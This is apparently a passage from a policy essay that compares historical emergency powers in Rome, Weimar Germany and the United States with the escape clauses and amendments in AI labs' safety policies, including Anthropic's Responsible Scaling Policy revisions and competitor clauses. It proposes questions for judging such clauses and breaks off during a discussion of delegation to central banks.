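Rome normally divided executive power between two consuls, who served for a year and could block each other. In a crisis, it could place a single dictator above them. John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino, in *The Law of the Exception* (2004), treat this office as the model for many later emergency powers.

When the Senate decided that the situation called for a dictator, a consul appointed one. The dictator commanded the army and could punish citizens without the usual right of appeal. He was supposed to leave office once he had dealt with the crisis, or after six months at the latest. He could suspend rights but not change the constitution, because his task was to restore the normal order.

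Ferejohn and Pasquino emphasise that the people who declared the emergency did not gain power from it. The consuls lost power, since they had to obey the dictator, so they had a reason not to appoint one lightly. Another advantage of the time limit was that a dictator had to leave even if he still saw enemies everywhere, so nobody had to agree that the danger had passed.

The last dictator of this kind served in 202 BC. The German legal theorist Carl Schmitt (1926), in *Dictatorship*, wrote that the office had become impractical. A likely reason is that six months was too short for the long wars Rome was by then fighting overseas. From 133 BC, the Senate instead issued a decree asking the consuls to protect the state. The consuls took this as permission to act without legal restrictions against citizens they considered enemies of the existing order. In 82 BC, a special law made the general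 Sulla dictator indefinitely, to reorganise the state, and Julius Caesar later held the office for life. The Romans had replaced a carefully limited power that no longer suited their crises with much looser ones.

The written limits may also deserve less credit than lawyers have given them. Van den Berge, in *Roman Dictatorship*, questions the usual legal reading of the office and calls for studying it in its political and religious setting. A dictator could expect to live among the same senators for the rest of his life, and this may have restrained him as much as the six-month limit did.

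### Article 48 in Weimar Germany

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution let the president use the army and suspend seven basic rights, including personal liberty and free speech, when public order was seriously disturbed or endangered. He had to inform the elected parliament, the Reichstag, immediately and revoke his measures if it asked him to. The constitution left the details to a later law, which the Reichstag never passed. OpenAI similarly put off specifying its safeguards for the Critical level.

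Presidents soon used the article for ordinary government. Clinton Rossiter, in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), counted more than 250 uses in less than 14 years. Historians usually attribute 136 of them to the first president, Friedrich Ebert, who first used it against armed uprisings and later to issue decrees on taxes and the currency.

The decisive test came in July 1930, when the Reichstag rejected the government's budget and President Hindenburg enacted it by decree. The Reichstag voted to revoke the decree, as Article 48 allowed. Hindenburg then used another article to dissolve the Reichstag and reissued the measures before the new one could meet. In the September election, the Nazi party rose from 12 seats to 107.

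After that, the Reichstag could still revoke emergency decrees, but the Social Democrats were reluctant to vote against further ones because another dissolution might help the Nazis again. Between 1930 and 1932, the number of laws the Reichstag passed each year fell from 98 to five, while the number of emergency decrees rose from five to at least 60.

The courts did little better. In July 1932, Chancellor Franz von Papen used Article 48 to remove the elected government of Prussia, the largest German state. Three months later, the constitutional court returned some formal rights to the ousted ministers but left Papen's commissioners in control.

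Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. The day after the Reichstag burned down that February, Hindenburg signed a decree suspending the seven rights "until further notice", and they stayed suspended until the regime fell in 1945. The police used the decree to arrest Communist deputies. In March, the remaining deputies passed the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws without parliament. The act was due to expire in 1937, but an expiry date offers no protection if the leader controls the people who vote on renewal. By then the Reichstag contained only Hitler's supporters, and they renewed it.

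Historians disagree about how far Article 48 caused the Weimar Republic's collapse. The republic might not have survived the uprisings and inflation of 1923 without it, and the article did not cause the Depression or the hostility between the parties. But rule by decree meant the parties no longer had to form a majority, and by 1933 Germans had become used to being governed that way.

The right to revoke an emergency measure can work when the leader can't remove the people who hold it. South Korea's president declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024, and soldiers entered the National Assembly. Within three hours, the 190 members who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law, and the president agreed to lift it before morning. Like the Reichstag, the assembly could demand an end to the emergency by majority vote, but unlike the German president, South Korea's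 president could not dissolve the legislature.

### American emergencies that do not end

In 1973, a US Senate committee found four national emergencies still in force, including one that Franklin Roosevelt had declared over the banks in 1933, according to the journalist Becky Little. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Under this law, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and each house of Congress must meet every six months to consider whether to end it. The act originally let Congress end an emergency by simple majorities in both houses, without the president's consent.

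This last safeguard disappeared because of an unrelated immigration case, *INS v. Chadha* (1983), in which the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't overturn executive decisions by a resolution that never goes to the president for signature or veto. Congress amended the act in 1985 to comply. If the president vetoes a resolution to end an emergency, two-thirds of both houses must now vote to override him. With every member voting, 34 senators or 146 representatives can keep an emergency in force. In 2019, majorities in both houses voted to end an emergency at the Mexican border, but the president vetoed the resolution and Congress could not override him.

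Presidents routinely renew most emergencies. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the number in force at 48 or more. Presidents also continue to declare new ones, including the one in the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026).

The Brennan Center's June 2026 list, *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, shows how seldom the one-year limit has ended an emergency. Of its first 33 entries, which run from 1979 to September 2001, nine were still in force, including the oldest, declared over Iran in November 1979. Presidents had revoked 22 and replaced several of those with newer declarations. One had expired because no president renewed it, and another emergency already protected the same property. The status of the remaining one is unclear.

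In September 2026, President Trump renewed the emergency that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 for the 25th year in a row. Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* quotes Julie Myers Wood, a former Treasury official, as saying that the related sanctions had lasted because "letting the authority lapse was unthinkable and reopening it was problematic". No president wants to have ended an emergency shortly before the next attack.

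Many of these emergencies only support sanctions against foreigners, and few Americans would notice if they ended, so the number in force overstates the damage. But it does show that a time limit accomplishes little when the person who benefits from the power can extend it with a notice. Some reformers want emergencies to end unless Congress votes to continue them. A bill that Senator Mike Lee introduced in 2019 would have required that vote within 30 days. Congress has not made that change, and Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, was still urging Congress to begin enacting limits in November 2026.

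### Statistical evidence of misuse

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) examined 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The study measured erosion with ratings from more than 3,000 country experts, which showed 54 cases of substantial decline or collapse, according to the pair's 2019 Good Authority article, *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy*. It combined the ratings with two datasets on declared emergencies and controlled for other influences, such as economic development and inequality.

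The 75% figure is a relative increase. If a democracy had a 2% chance of declining in a normal year, it would have a 3.5% chance under an emergency. The estimate also depends on the method, since it was 59% in an earlier version of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019).

A harder problem is that whatever prompts a state of emergency may also damage democracy. Suppose that 20 of 100 democracies are in serious unrest, which gives each a 10% chance of democratic decline, compared with 2% for a calm country, and that declaring an emergency has no effect on these chances. If ten of the troubled countries and ten of the calm ones declare an emergency, their average chance of decline is 6%, compared with 3% for the other 80. The countries that declared emergencies would be twice as likely to decline, even though the declarations did no harm.

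A leader who already plans to dismantle democracy may also declare an emergency as a first step. The title of Lührmann and Rooney's earlier version allows for this by comparing emergencies to a fever, which is a symptom of illness and may make it worse. Crises may also harm democracy by means other than emergency powers. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorism is more likely to do so by encouraging a repressive state apparatus and populist politics. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* found a clear link between emergencies and faster erosion in five countries, but it was likely to find one because those countries included Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey.

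Natural disasters offer a better test, because no government causes an earthquake in order to seize power. The economists Bjørnskov and Voigt, in *Emergencies*, studied 122 countries from 1990 to 2011, using 1,511 yearly observations in which a disaster had affected at least one person in a thousand. They scored each constitution from 0 to 1 on how easily a government can declare an emergency, and from 0 to 1 on the powers it then gains. Those powers are dissolving parliament, suspending rights, and seizing property or censoring the press. In simplified form, they estimated

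ln(deaths) = a + b ln(people affected) + c(ease) + d(powers) + other factors

The other factors included population, income, region and the previous year's deaths. If emergency powers help governments save lives, d should be negative, but it was +0.807, with a standard error of 0.296. Taken literally, a country whose constitution grants all the powers has about 2.2 times as many deaths as a similar country whose constitution grants none. The margin of error runs from about 1.3 to 4 times. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the effect. The ease of declaring an emergency had no clear effect on deaths.

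Bjørnskov and Voigt considered whether countries with more dangerous environments had written more permissive constitutions. They found almost no correlation and interpreted the association between emergency powers and deaths as causal. This interpretation is too confident, because the association was the same whether or not the government declared an emergency, and it is hard to see how powers that were never activated could kill people. A ruler who wants strong emergency powers may also neglect building codes and hospitals, so the constitution may partly be a sign of bad government. The study is better evidence that these powers fail to save lives than that they cause deaths.

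In earlier work, they found that when declaring an emergency is easier, governments do so more often after natural disasters but not after political turmoil. During turmoil, a government may want emergency powers enough to go through whatever procedure the constitution requires.

Some governments ignore the procedure. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali judged 115 of 853 declarations unlawful, or about 13%. Political turmoil again made misuse more likely. The researchers also found that, among the 97 emergencies governments declared in response to domestic events, unlawful declarations were more likely where the constitution listed more grounds for an emergency. Drafters of an escape clause should therefore not assume that a long list of permitted reasons will keep leaders within it, even though such a list leaves fewer situations outside the law.

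### Whether law can control an emergency

In *Political Theology* (1922), Carl Schmitt argued that nobody can specify in advance what counts as an extreme emergency or what a government may need to do in one. He concluded that the real ruler is whoever decides that an emergency exists. He applied this thinking to Article 48 of the Weimar constitution, arguing that the president's measures could go beyond suspending the seven rights it listed. He helped defend Papen's 1932 takeover of Prussia in court and joined the Nazi party in 1933.

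He was probably right that no list of emergencies can be complete, and the same is true of an AI lab's list of dangerous situations. But law can still limit the response. Rome's six-month term applied to every dictator whatever the crisis, so nobody had to predict the crisis to write it. People writing a rule can settle who decides, for how long and with what exceptions, without knowing what will happen.

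Bruce Ackerman proposed a limit of this kind in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written after the September 11 attacks. The executive could act alone for a week or two. Continuing for two months would require a majority in the legislature, then 60% for the next two months, 70% for the two after that, and 80% for every later extension. If three-quarters of the legislature steadily supported an emergency, it would pass the first three votes and fail the fourth, ending after a little over six months. Under current American law, a president with the same support could renew it indefinitely.

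Ackerman would also give the opposition control of the committees that oversee the emergency, so members voting on an extension would not depend on the executive for information. A determined minority could end the state of emergency while the danger was still real. He accepted this risk because he thought a long state of emergency would do more damage, and because the legislature could still pass ordinary laws against a lasting danger.

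On a board of seven, Ackerman's rising thresholds would require four votes at first, then five, five again, and finally six. But a legislature contains an opposition that wants the government to fail, while directors often owe their seats to one another. If all seven think alike, requiring six votes is hardly stricter than requiring four. For a rising threshold to work, the board therefore needs at least two directors whom the executives did not choose and cannot remove.

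Oren Gross preferred laws without emergency exceptions. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), he argued that officials who believe they must break the law in an emergency should do so openly and let the public decide whether to approve or punish them. In 1861, for example, Abraham Lincoln enlarged the army without authority from Congress, then reported it, and Congress approved it that August. Gross wanted to keep the rule intact because once a law permits something like torture in emergencies, officials may come to treat more and more cases as emergencies. An official who breaks an absolute ban still has to hope the public will forgive it.

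This depends on whether the people judging an official can recognise a real emergency. Suppose the penalty for breaking a rule is 100, and the public forgives 90% of officials who faced a real emergency and 20% of those who did not. The expected penalty is 10 in the first case and 80 in the second, so officials have a strong reason to break the rule only when necessary. If the public can't tell the two groups apart and forgives half of each, the expected penalty is 50 either way, and it deters necessary violations as much as unnecessary ones. Officials who can keep a violation secret face no penalty, and a frightened public may forgive almost any violation.

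In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule place more trust in the executive. They argue that courts and legislatures should largely defer to it in emergencies because it has better information and can act faster and more secretly. They doubt the common claims that governments panic in a crisis and that emergency powers always remain after it ends, and point out that Americans regained many civil liberties after earlier wars. They also think outside review can do harm, since a mistaken delay may let an attack succeed.

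The American emergencies that have lasted for decades count against Posner and Vermeule's advice to defer to the executive, though a permanent sanctions programme is a much milder failure than permanent censorship. That advice also depends on restraints other than law. *The Executive Unbound* (2010) argues that elections and public opinion do more than statutes to control a president. It suggests that a well-meaning president can earn trust by giving up some control, for example by appointing members of the other party. The public does not elect a lab's chief executive, so the case for deferring to one is weaker. But Posner and Vermeule are right about the value of speed, and a lab's leaders should be able to take protective steps without waiting for a vote.

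### A checklist for an escape clause

The main features of the three constitutional systems are easier to compare side by side.

| Question | Rome, before 202 BC | Weimar Germany | United States, since 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares the emergency? | The Senate, with a consul making the appointment | The president | The president |
| Who acts? | The dictator | The president and his chancellor | The president |
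| What may nobody touch? | The constitution | Rights outside the seven listed, though Schmitt disputed this | The constitution and the limits in each statute |
| When does it lapse? | After six months at most | On no fixed date | After a year |
| What does renewal need? | A new appointment | Nothing | A notice from the president |
| Who can end it early? | The dictator, by resigning | The Reichstag, which the president could dissolve | The president, or Congress with two-thirds of both houses against a veto |

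A board that is writing or judging a lab's escape clause can ask the same questions, with the past failures in mind:

1. **Who declares?** Someone other than the executives should decide that the conditions for suspending a rule exist. If executives have to declare it themselves because time is short, their declaration should last only a few days without outside approval.
2. **Who acts?** The person who uses the extra freedom should not be able to prolong it. The clause could also follow the Roman example and make executives give up some control while it is in force, so that asking for a suspension is unattractive in ordinary times.
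3. **What may nobody touch?** The clause should name the protections that survive every emergency. Monitoring, security for model weights and the reviewers' access to information are good candidates. So is the clause itself, because a leader who can rewrite it during the emergency has no limits.
4. **When does it lapse?** It should end on a date, whether or not anyone agrees that the danger has passed. The date should suit the kind of emergency the lab expects, since people will find a way around a limit that is much too short.
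5. **What does renewal need?** Silence should end the suspension, and each extension should be harder to obtain than the last. The people who vote on it should not owe their positions to those who are asking.
6. **Who reviews?** The reviewers need power to end the suspension early, protection against dismissal, and evidence that does not come only from the executives. Afterwards they should publish whether it was justified, because a penalty can deter misuse only if someone establishes what happened.

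The historical cases most strongly support the fifth and sixth questions, and the disaster study gives some support to the third. No study shows how a clause with good answers to all six would perform. Rome comes closest to having had such a clause, but its records are the poorest of all the cases.

### Where a company differs from a state

A government usually suspends rules to gain power over its own citizens, who may be able to vote it out later. A lab that suspends a safeguard puts the public at risk, most of whom have no vote in the company. The public judgement that Gross relies on and the elections that Posner and Vermeule rely on can't work as checks inside a lab unless an outside body represents the people at risk.

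Everyone can see a flood or an invasion, but only the lab may have seen the test results behind its emergency, so a reviewer would learn about it from the executives who want the suspension. The emergency periods in constitutional law are also far too long for a lab. OpenAI released several models within six months in 2026, so a lab's clause would need to measure the first suspension in days and extensions in weeks.

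A company is in some respects easier to bind than a state. Schmitt's argument is about sovereigns, who have nobody above them to decide whether an emergency is real. A lab is subject to courts that can enforce its contracts and regulators that can inspect it, so an outside authority can make that decision. Employees can also resign or report a violation much more easily than citizens can leave a country.

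However, the effects of a suspension may be harder to reverse at an AI lab than in a country. When a state of emergency ends, a government can release its prisoners and let newspapers reopen. A lab that trains a dangerous model while its safeguards are suspended still has the model when they return. If thieves copied the weights during the suspension, restoring the safeguards won't undo the theft. A lab's escape clause should therefore also specify what happens to anything the lab built or released during the suspension. The simplest rule is that the lab must stop using any such system the day the suspension ends, until the system meets the ordinary rules.

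## Exceptions and amendments in the labs' own safety policies

Under Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, the company could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The company's example was a "clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, if AI could help with the defence. Williams and Freund describe this as a narrow exception.

The second version of Anthropic's safety policy, from October 2024, contained a competitor clause. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In return, Anthropic promised to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

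The 2024 exception was much easier to claim. Other people could probably have seen an imminent catastrophe too, whereas the 2024 wording only required Anthropic's leaders to predict what a rival would achieve in private and judge its safeguards inferior to their own.

### Competitor clauses at other labs

OpenAI added a competitor clause with stricter conditions in April 2025. To lower its safeguards under the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released a model at one of OpenAI's thresholds without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change. It must remain more protective than the rival and share information to show that it is.

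The last condition sets a minimum, but that minimum depends on a rival's safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards rate 10 on some scale and a rival's rate 4, OpenAI can lower its own to just above 4. If another lab then releases a similar model with safeguards that rate 2, OpenAI can lower its own again, to just above 2.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was looser. It described some precautions as recommendations for the whole industry, and whether Google DeepMind adopted them might depend on whether other developers did. Under Meta's framework from the same month, a model crossed the highest threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. If a rival had already released something equally dangerous, Meta could therefore argue that its own model was below the threshold and that it needed no exception.

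### Eight amendments in under three years

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful lab pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, had not yet arisen. According to the policy's change log, the company had by then changed its rules eight times.

| Version | Effective date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Replaced fixed tests with a general argument that a model is far enough from the thresholds; allowed six months between full assessments instead of three |
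| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Split the AI research threshold in two; dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level one level ahead |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the third-level security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Rewrote the whole policy and dropped the implied promise to pause |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold and the company's freedom to pause |
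| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust a role in outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revised the AI research threshold again; let fewer employees see unredacted Risk Reports |

Version 3.4 was still the current policy when Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, discussed it on 12 November.

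Anthropic gave reasonable grounds for many of these changes, and version 3.2 made its executives easier to check. But a lab can also amend a rule it has failed to follow so that the same conduct complies. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. In another area, it had not designed its tests to show the required safety margin, because its methods could not measure one reliably. The new version lengthened the interval between tests and removed the margin requirement. Anthropic disclosed both lapses and considered the risk minimal, which is probably right for a delay of three days. But it could have used the same procedure after a more serious lapse.

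The May 2025 change is harder to assess. Anthropic made it eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model to receive its third-level safeguards. The security standard for that level had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers Anthropic had to be able to stop. The amendment excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

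Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons. It said they were more likely to get such a model through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. This is plausible, although one employee who leaked the weights could give many people an unguarded copy. The change came just before a launch and made that launch easier to justify, which counts against the company. Anthropic could have avoided some of the suspicion by publishing its reasoning months earlier, when it was still planning the safeguards.

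### What replaced the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that language and separated the company's own plans from its recommendations to the industry.

Anthropic's recommendations for all developers differ most from its own plans at the threshold for automated AI research. It recommends that every developer at this level be able to make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states can't cause catastrophe by stealing its model weights. Its own plan is to complete ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, test its models' behaviour systematically, and publish the results. The recommendation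 sets a standard of safety, but Anthropic could complete most of its own plan without being safe.

Anthropic defended the split by citing a report on the security of model weights from RAND, a research organisation. RAND judged the highest security level in the report "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its own upper safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

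An appendix to the policy commits Anthropic to do more in certain cases. If the company has, or will soon have, a model at the threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If only one competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay development or release.

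Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the default. The old policy started with strict safeguards and let Anthropic lower them because of a rival, while the new one starts with weaker safeguards that evidence about rivals can raise. The change matters because the evidence will often be unclear, as Anthropic expects. Suppose the company faces ten such decisions. In three it can show that a rival is reckless, in two that it has a clear lead or that its rivals are careful, and in five it can't tell. Strict safeguards would apply in seven cases under the old policy but only two under the new one.

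Version 3.4 has one strong check on arguments about rivals. A marginal risk analysis is an argument that a company's models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report that contains it. The trust otherwise influences decisions about models only through appointments and information. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer prepare the decision, and they could avoid the requirement by arguing that the risk is low in absolute terms.

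### Risk Reports and the roadmap

Anthropic introduced two forms of disclosure to make up for the missing promise. One of them, the Risk Report, has to cover each major danger, the safeguards against it, and the risk that remains. It must also explain why the benefits justify that risk, and review earlier decisions to use powerful models inside the company. Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and then inform the board and the trust.

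Outside review is required if the trust requests it, or if a report covers a model at the automated research threshold and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. Reviewers see an almost complete version, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and may criticise it publicly as long as they keep its secrets.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how a reviewer can add to a lab's own report. Anthropic estimated in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that AI progress had sped up by less than the threshold factor of two. METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures, according to Zinner. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration.

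METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that it had not. The public could not have followed this disagreement because the figures were private. METR published its review on 5 November, nearly four months after 15 July, so the review could inform later decisions but not the use of those models over the summer. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, although METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had done so.

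The other form of disclosure is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that Anthropic grades in public. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic promises to try not to weaken a goal just because the company can't achieve it. Anthropic makes no similar promise about amendments to the policy itself.

One of Anthropic's goals was to launch unconventional security research projects, which it could do without making anything safer. In April 2026 it announced that it had launched them and replaced the goal with more detailed ones. A more demanding goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks related to chemical and biological weapons, at least as good as all the participants in the company's bug bounty combined. (A bug bounty pays outsiders who find flaws.) Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it would succeed by January 2027. It compared an automated system with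 bounties it had run between April and September, and recorded the goal as complete on 6 October (*Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, 2026). Anthropic could have failed to meet this goal, so outsiders learn more from its completion, even though Anthropic did the grading.

### A threshold that moved as models approached it

The AI research threshold has changed more than any other. From March 2025, a model reached the lower of its two levels if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company then had to make an affirmative case, a reasoned explanation of how it had reduced the risk from misaligned models to an acceptable level.

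On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this level, but admitted that ruling it out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the level and kept only the higher one. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and promised similar reports for more capable models, so the danger would still be examined. But the change postponed an obligation that was about to become due.

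Anthropic can now meet the threshold in two ways. One is a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost. The other is a doubling in the rate of AI progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have before. For example, if three times the computing power and three times the efficiency normally make training nine times more effective in a year, a doubled rate would make it about 81 times (9 × 9) more effective. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

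The July revision, version 3.4, settled a difficult case. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its usual rate without AI tools, and the tools bring it back to normal. AI has doubled the rate compared with what it would have been, but the actual rate has not changed. This does not count under version 3.4, because Anthropic wants the threshold to identify self-reinforcing progress. That aim is coherent, but the lab would still depend on AI for half of its progress, and someone mainly worried about weak human oversight might want a threshold for that too.

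On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based the determination on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. The policy allows this because it applies when Anthropic observes "or expects" a doubling. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

### The dispute over version 3.0

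Karnofsky opposes rigid commitments partly because they create pressure not to declare a threshold crossed, and because they can require safeguards so demanding that no company could adopt them alone without nearly stopping development. He also argues that people should have expected major changes, because a new kind of policy was always likely to need them and his own writing had presented such commitments as a route to regulation and discussed escape clauses. Political support for slowing AI turned out to be much weaker than he had hoped, and he worried that demanding too much could do harm.

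Critics who replied to Karnofsky thought Anthropic had broken a promise. One recalled hearing from employees more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to act otherwise. Others had expected Anthropic to adjust particular safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the link between dangerous capabilities and a pause. They said people had made career decisions because of that link. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what, or who had relied on it.

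This matters because a broken promise does most harm to those who have acted on it. Neither side has offered much more than recollections, so nobody knows how many people did. Williams and Freund consider the promise conditional from the start, because of the escape clause, and had doubted that Anthropic would pause. But they also think the company gave the impression of a binding commitment and did not correct it. Version 2.2 could well have given that impression, since it put the commitment in the first sentence of its summary and the competitor clause in a footnote.

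A second criticism is that if competition was forcing Anthropic to give up a safeguard, the company should have said so loudly in public and campaigned for a general pause. Williams and Freund argue more mildly that, by its own reasoning, Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation. In November 2026, Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems improving themselves. He still called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, so the proposal answers Williams and Freund better than it answers the critics who wanted a pause.

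Williams and Freund compare three options that Anthropic had:

| Option | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise and actually pause | Would signal that the company takes the risk seriously, and might prompt others to act | Anthropic falls behind and, in its view, can no longer do useful safety research |
| Keep the promise and use the escape clause | The promise survives on paper | The company has a reason to understate the risk it adds |
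| Drop the promise, explain why and disclose more | The stated policy matches what leaders would do | Models with unacceptable risks become more likely to reach the public |

They reacted negatively to the third at first but now prefer it. They think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment the company won't follow. They still worry that other labs will copy the weaker commitment without the added disclosure. They also doubt that a Risk Report describing an unacceptable danger would alarm people as much as a pause would.

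Their preference is reasonable among those three, but Anthropic could also have made a smaller promise that it could keep. For example, it could have promised to pause for a fixed time, say 30 days, at each new threshold, which would have delayed it much less than an indefinite halt. Williams and Freund themselves suggest minimum spending on the roadmap's safety goals and a requirement that the board approve the release of any model above a certain level.

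Later events give Karnofsky some support. He predicted that a company would be more willing to declare a threshold crossed if doing so did not force it to stop. Anthropic made such a declaration less than nine months after version 3.0 removed the pause. Other pressures could also explain it. METR had published its doubts five days earlier, and thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quoted METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that the threshold seemed to have "already been crossed". Anthropic was also selling shares, and letting investors find out later would have been risky. It had already warned in an earlier version of the prospectus, from before METR's review appeared, that it might imminently meet the threshold.

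### Why a lab that can amend doesn't need an exception

When leaders suspend a rule, it stays in place. They admit that it applies, claim that the conditions for an exception exist, and are supposed to return to it afterwards. If they amend the rule instead, they replace it, so they don't have to claim that anything unusual has happened or return to the old version later.

The six questions used above for constitutional emergencies show how much easier an amendment can be. The table compares two competitor clauses with the two ways Anthropic could relax its precautions under version 3.4.

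| Question | Anthropic's 2024 clause | OpenAI's 2025 clause | Anthropic in 2026, arguing marginal risk | Anthropic in 2026, amending the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares? | Anthropic | OpenAI, after confirming the facts | The chief executive and scaling officer, with the approval of the board and the trust | The same two officers propose, and the board approves after consulting the trust |
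| Who acts? | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's executives | Anthropic's executives |
| What may nobody touch? | Nothing named | A level of protection above the rival's | The existing third-level protections | Nothing |
| When does it lapse? | On no fixed date | On no fixed date | In effect with the next Risk Report, after three to six months | Never |
| What does renewal need? | Nothing | Nothing | New approval, if the next report relies on the same argument | No renewal needed |
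| Who reviews? | Nobody named | The board's safety committee, if it chooses | Outside experts, in some cases | Nobody in particular, though Anthropic must publish the change |

The competitor clauses do badly on the fourth and fifth questions. Either could stay in effect for years after the rival had improved its safeguards or gone out of business. Anthropic's 2026 procedure for marginal risk does considerably better, because two bodies have to approve it and Anthropic must make the argument again in each report.

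That procedure requires the trust's approval, but Anthropic only has to consult the trust about an amendment. If the trustees refused to approve a Risk Report, the executives could propose removing the requirement for their approval, and the written procedure would allow the board to agree. The directors might well refuse, especially those the trust elected. Anthropic may publish an amended policy on the day it takes effect.

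A rule is therefore only as strong as the easiest way around it. Suppose leaders would face a penalty of 5, in criticism and lost trust, for invoking an exception, but a penalty of only 2 for amending the rule, because few people read a change log. Leaders who want to proceed will amend, and the penalty of 5 will have no effect. A board wastes its effort if it carefully designs an escape clause but leaves amendment easy.

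A promise made outside the policy may be weaker still. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a 14-day waiting period before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry. He said Anthropic hoped to formalise such voluntary steps over time. Unless the waiting period becomes part of the policy, the company could shorten it without a vote or an entry in the change log.

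Labs need to amend their policies. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, for example, would have remained poorly matched to the danger if nobody could have revised it. A board can allow for this by letting stricter rules take effect at once and applying looser ones only to models that the lab has not yet begun to train. Under such a rule, the amendment of May 2025 would not have covered Claude Opus 4. If Anthropic could not meet the earlier security standard, it would have had to delay the model or openly claim an exception.

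## Who should hold the power to decide

Anthropic's board can loosen the company's policy after merely consulting the trust, so the policy's strength depends partly on who the directors are. The same is true of any rule that leaves room for judgement. Delegation still leaves room for judgement but gives the decision to someone else. Economists have studied delegation at length because many governments let an independent central bank set interest rates.

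### How strict the decider should be

In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff (1985) asked whom a society should appoint to run its central bank. Suppose the appointee gives output a weight of b in the inflation model, where society's own weight is λ. She takes people's expectations as fixed, as before, and average inflation is bk instead of λk. After a shock ε, output differs from its normal level by ε/(1 + b). A stricter appointee, with a smaller b, brings lower average inflation but larger swings in output.

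Society still judges the result by its own weight, so its average loss is

½[λk² + b²k² + σ²(λ + b²)/(1 + b)²]

The loss is lowest when b, the weight the appointee puts on output, is between zero and society's own weight, λ. An appointee who cares only about inflation ignores every shock. If she cared slightly about output, she could soften the swings in output while adding almost no inflation. An appointee who shares society's view already responds to shocks about as well as anyone could, so making her slightly stricter about inflation reduces it noticeably and hardly worsens her response.

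With λ = 1 and k = 2, as in the earlier examples, the average losses are:

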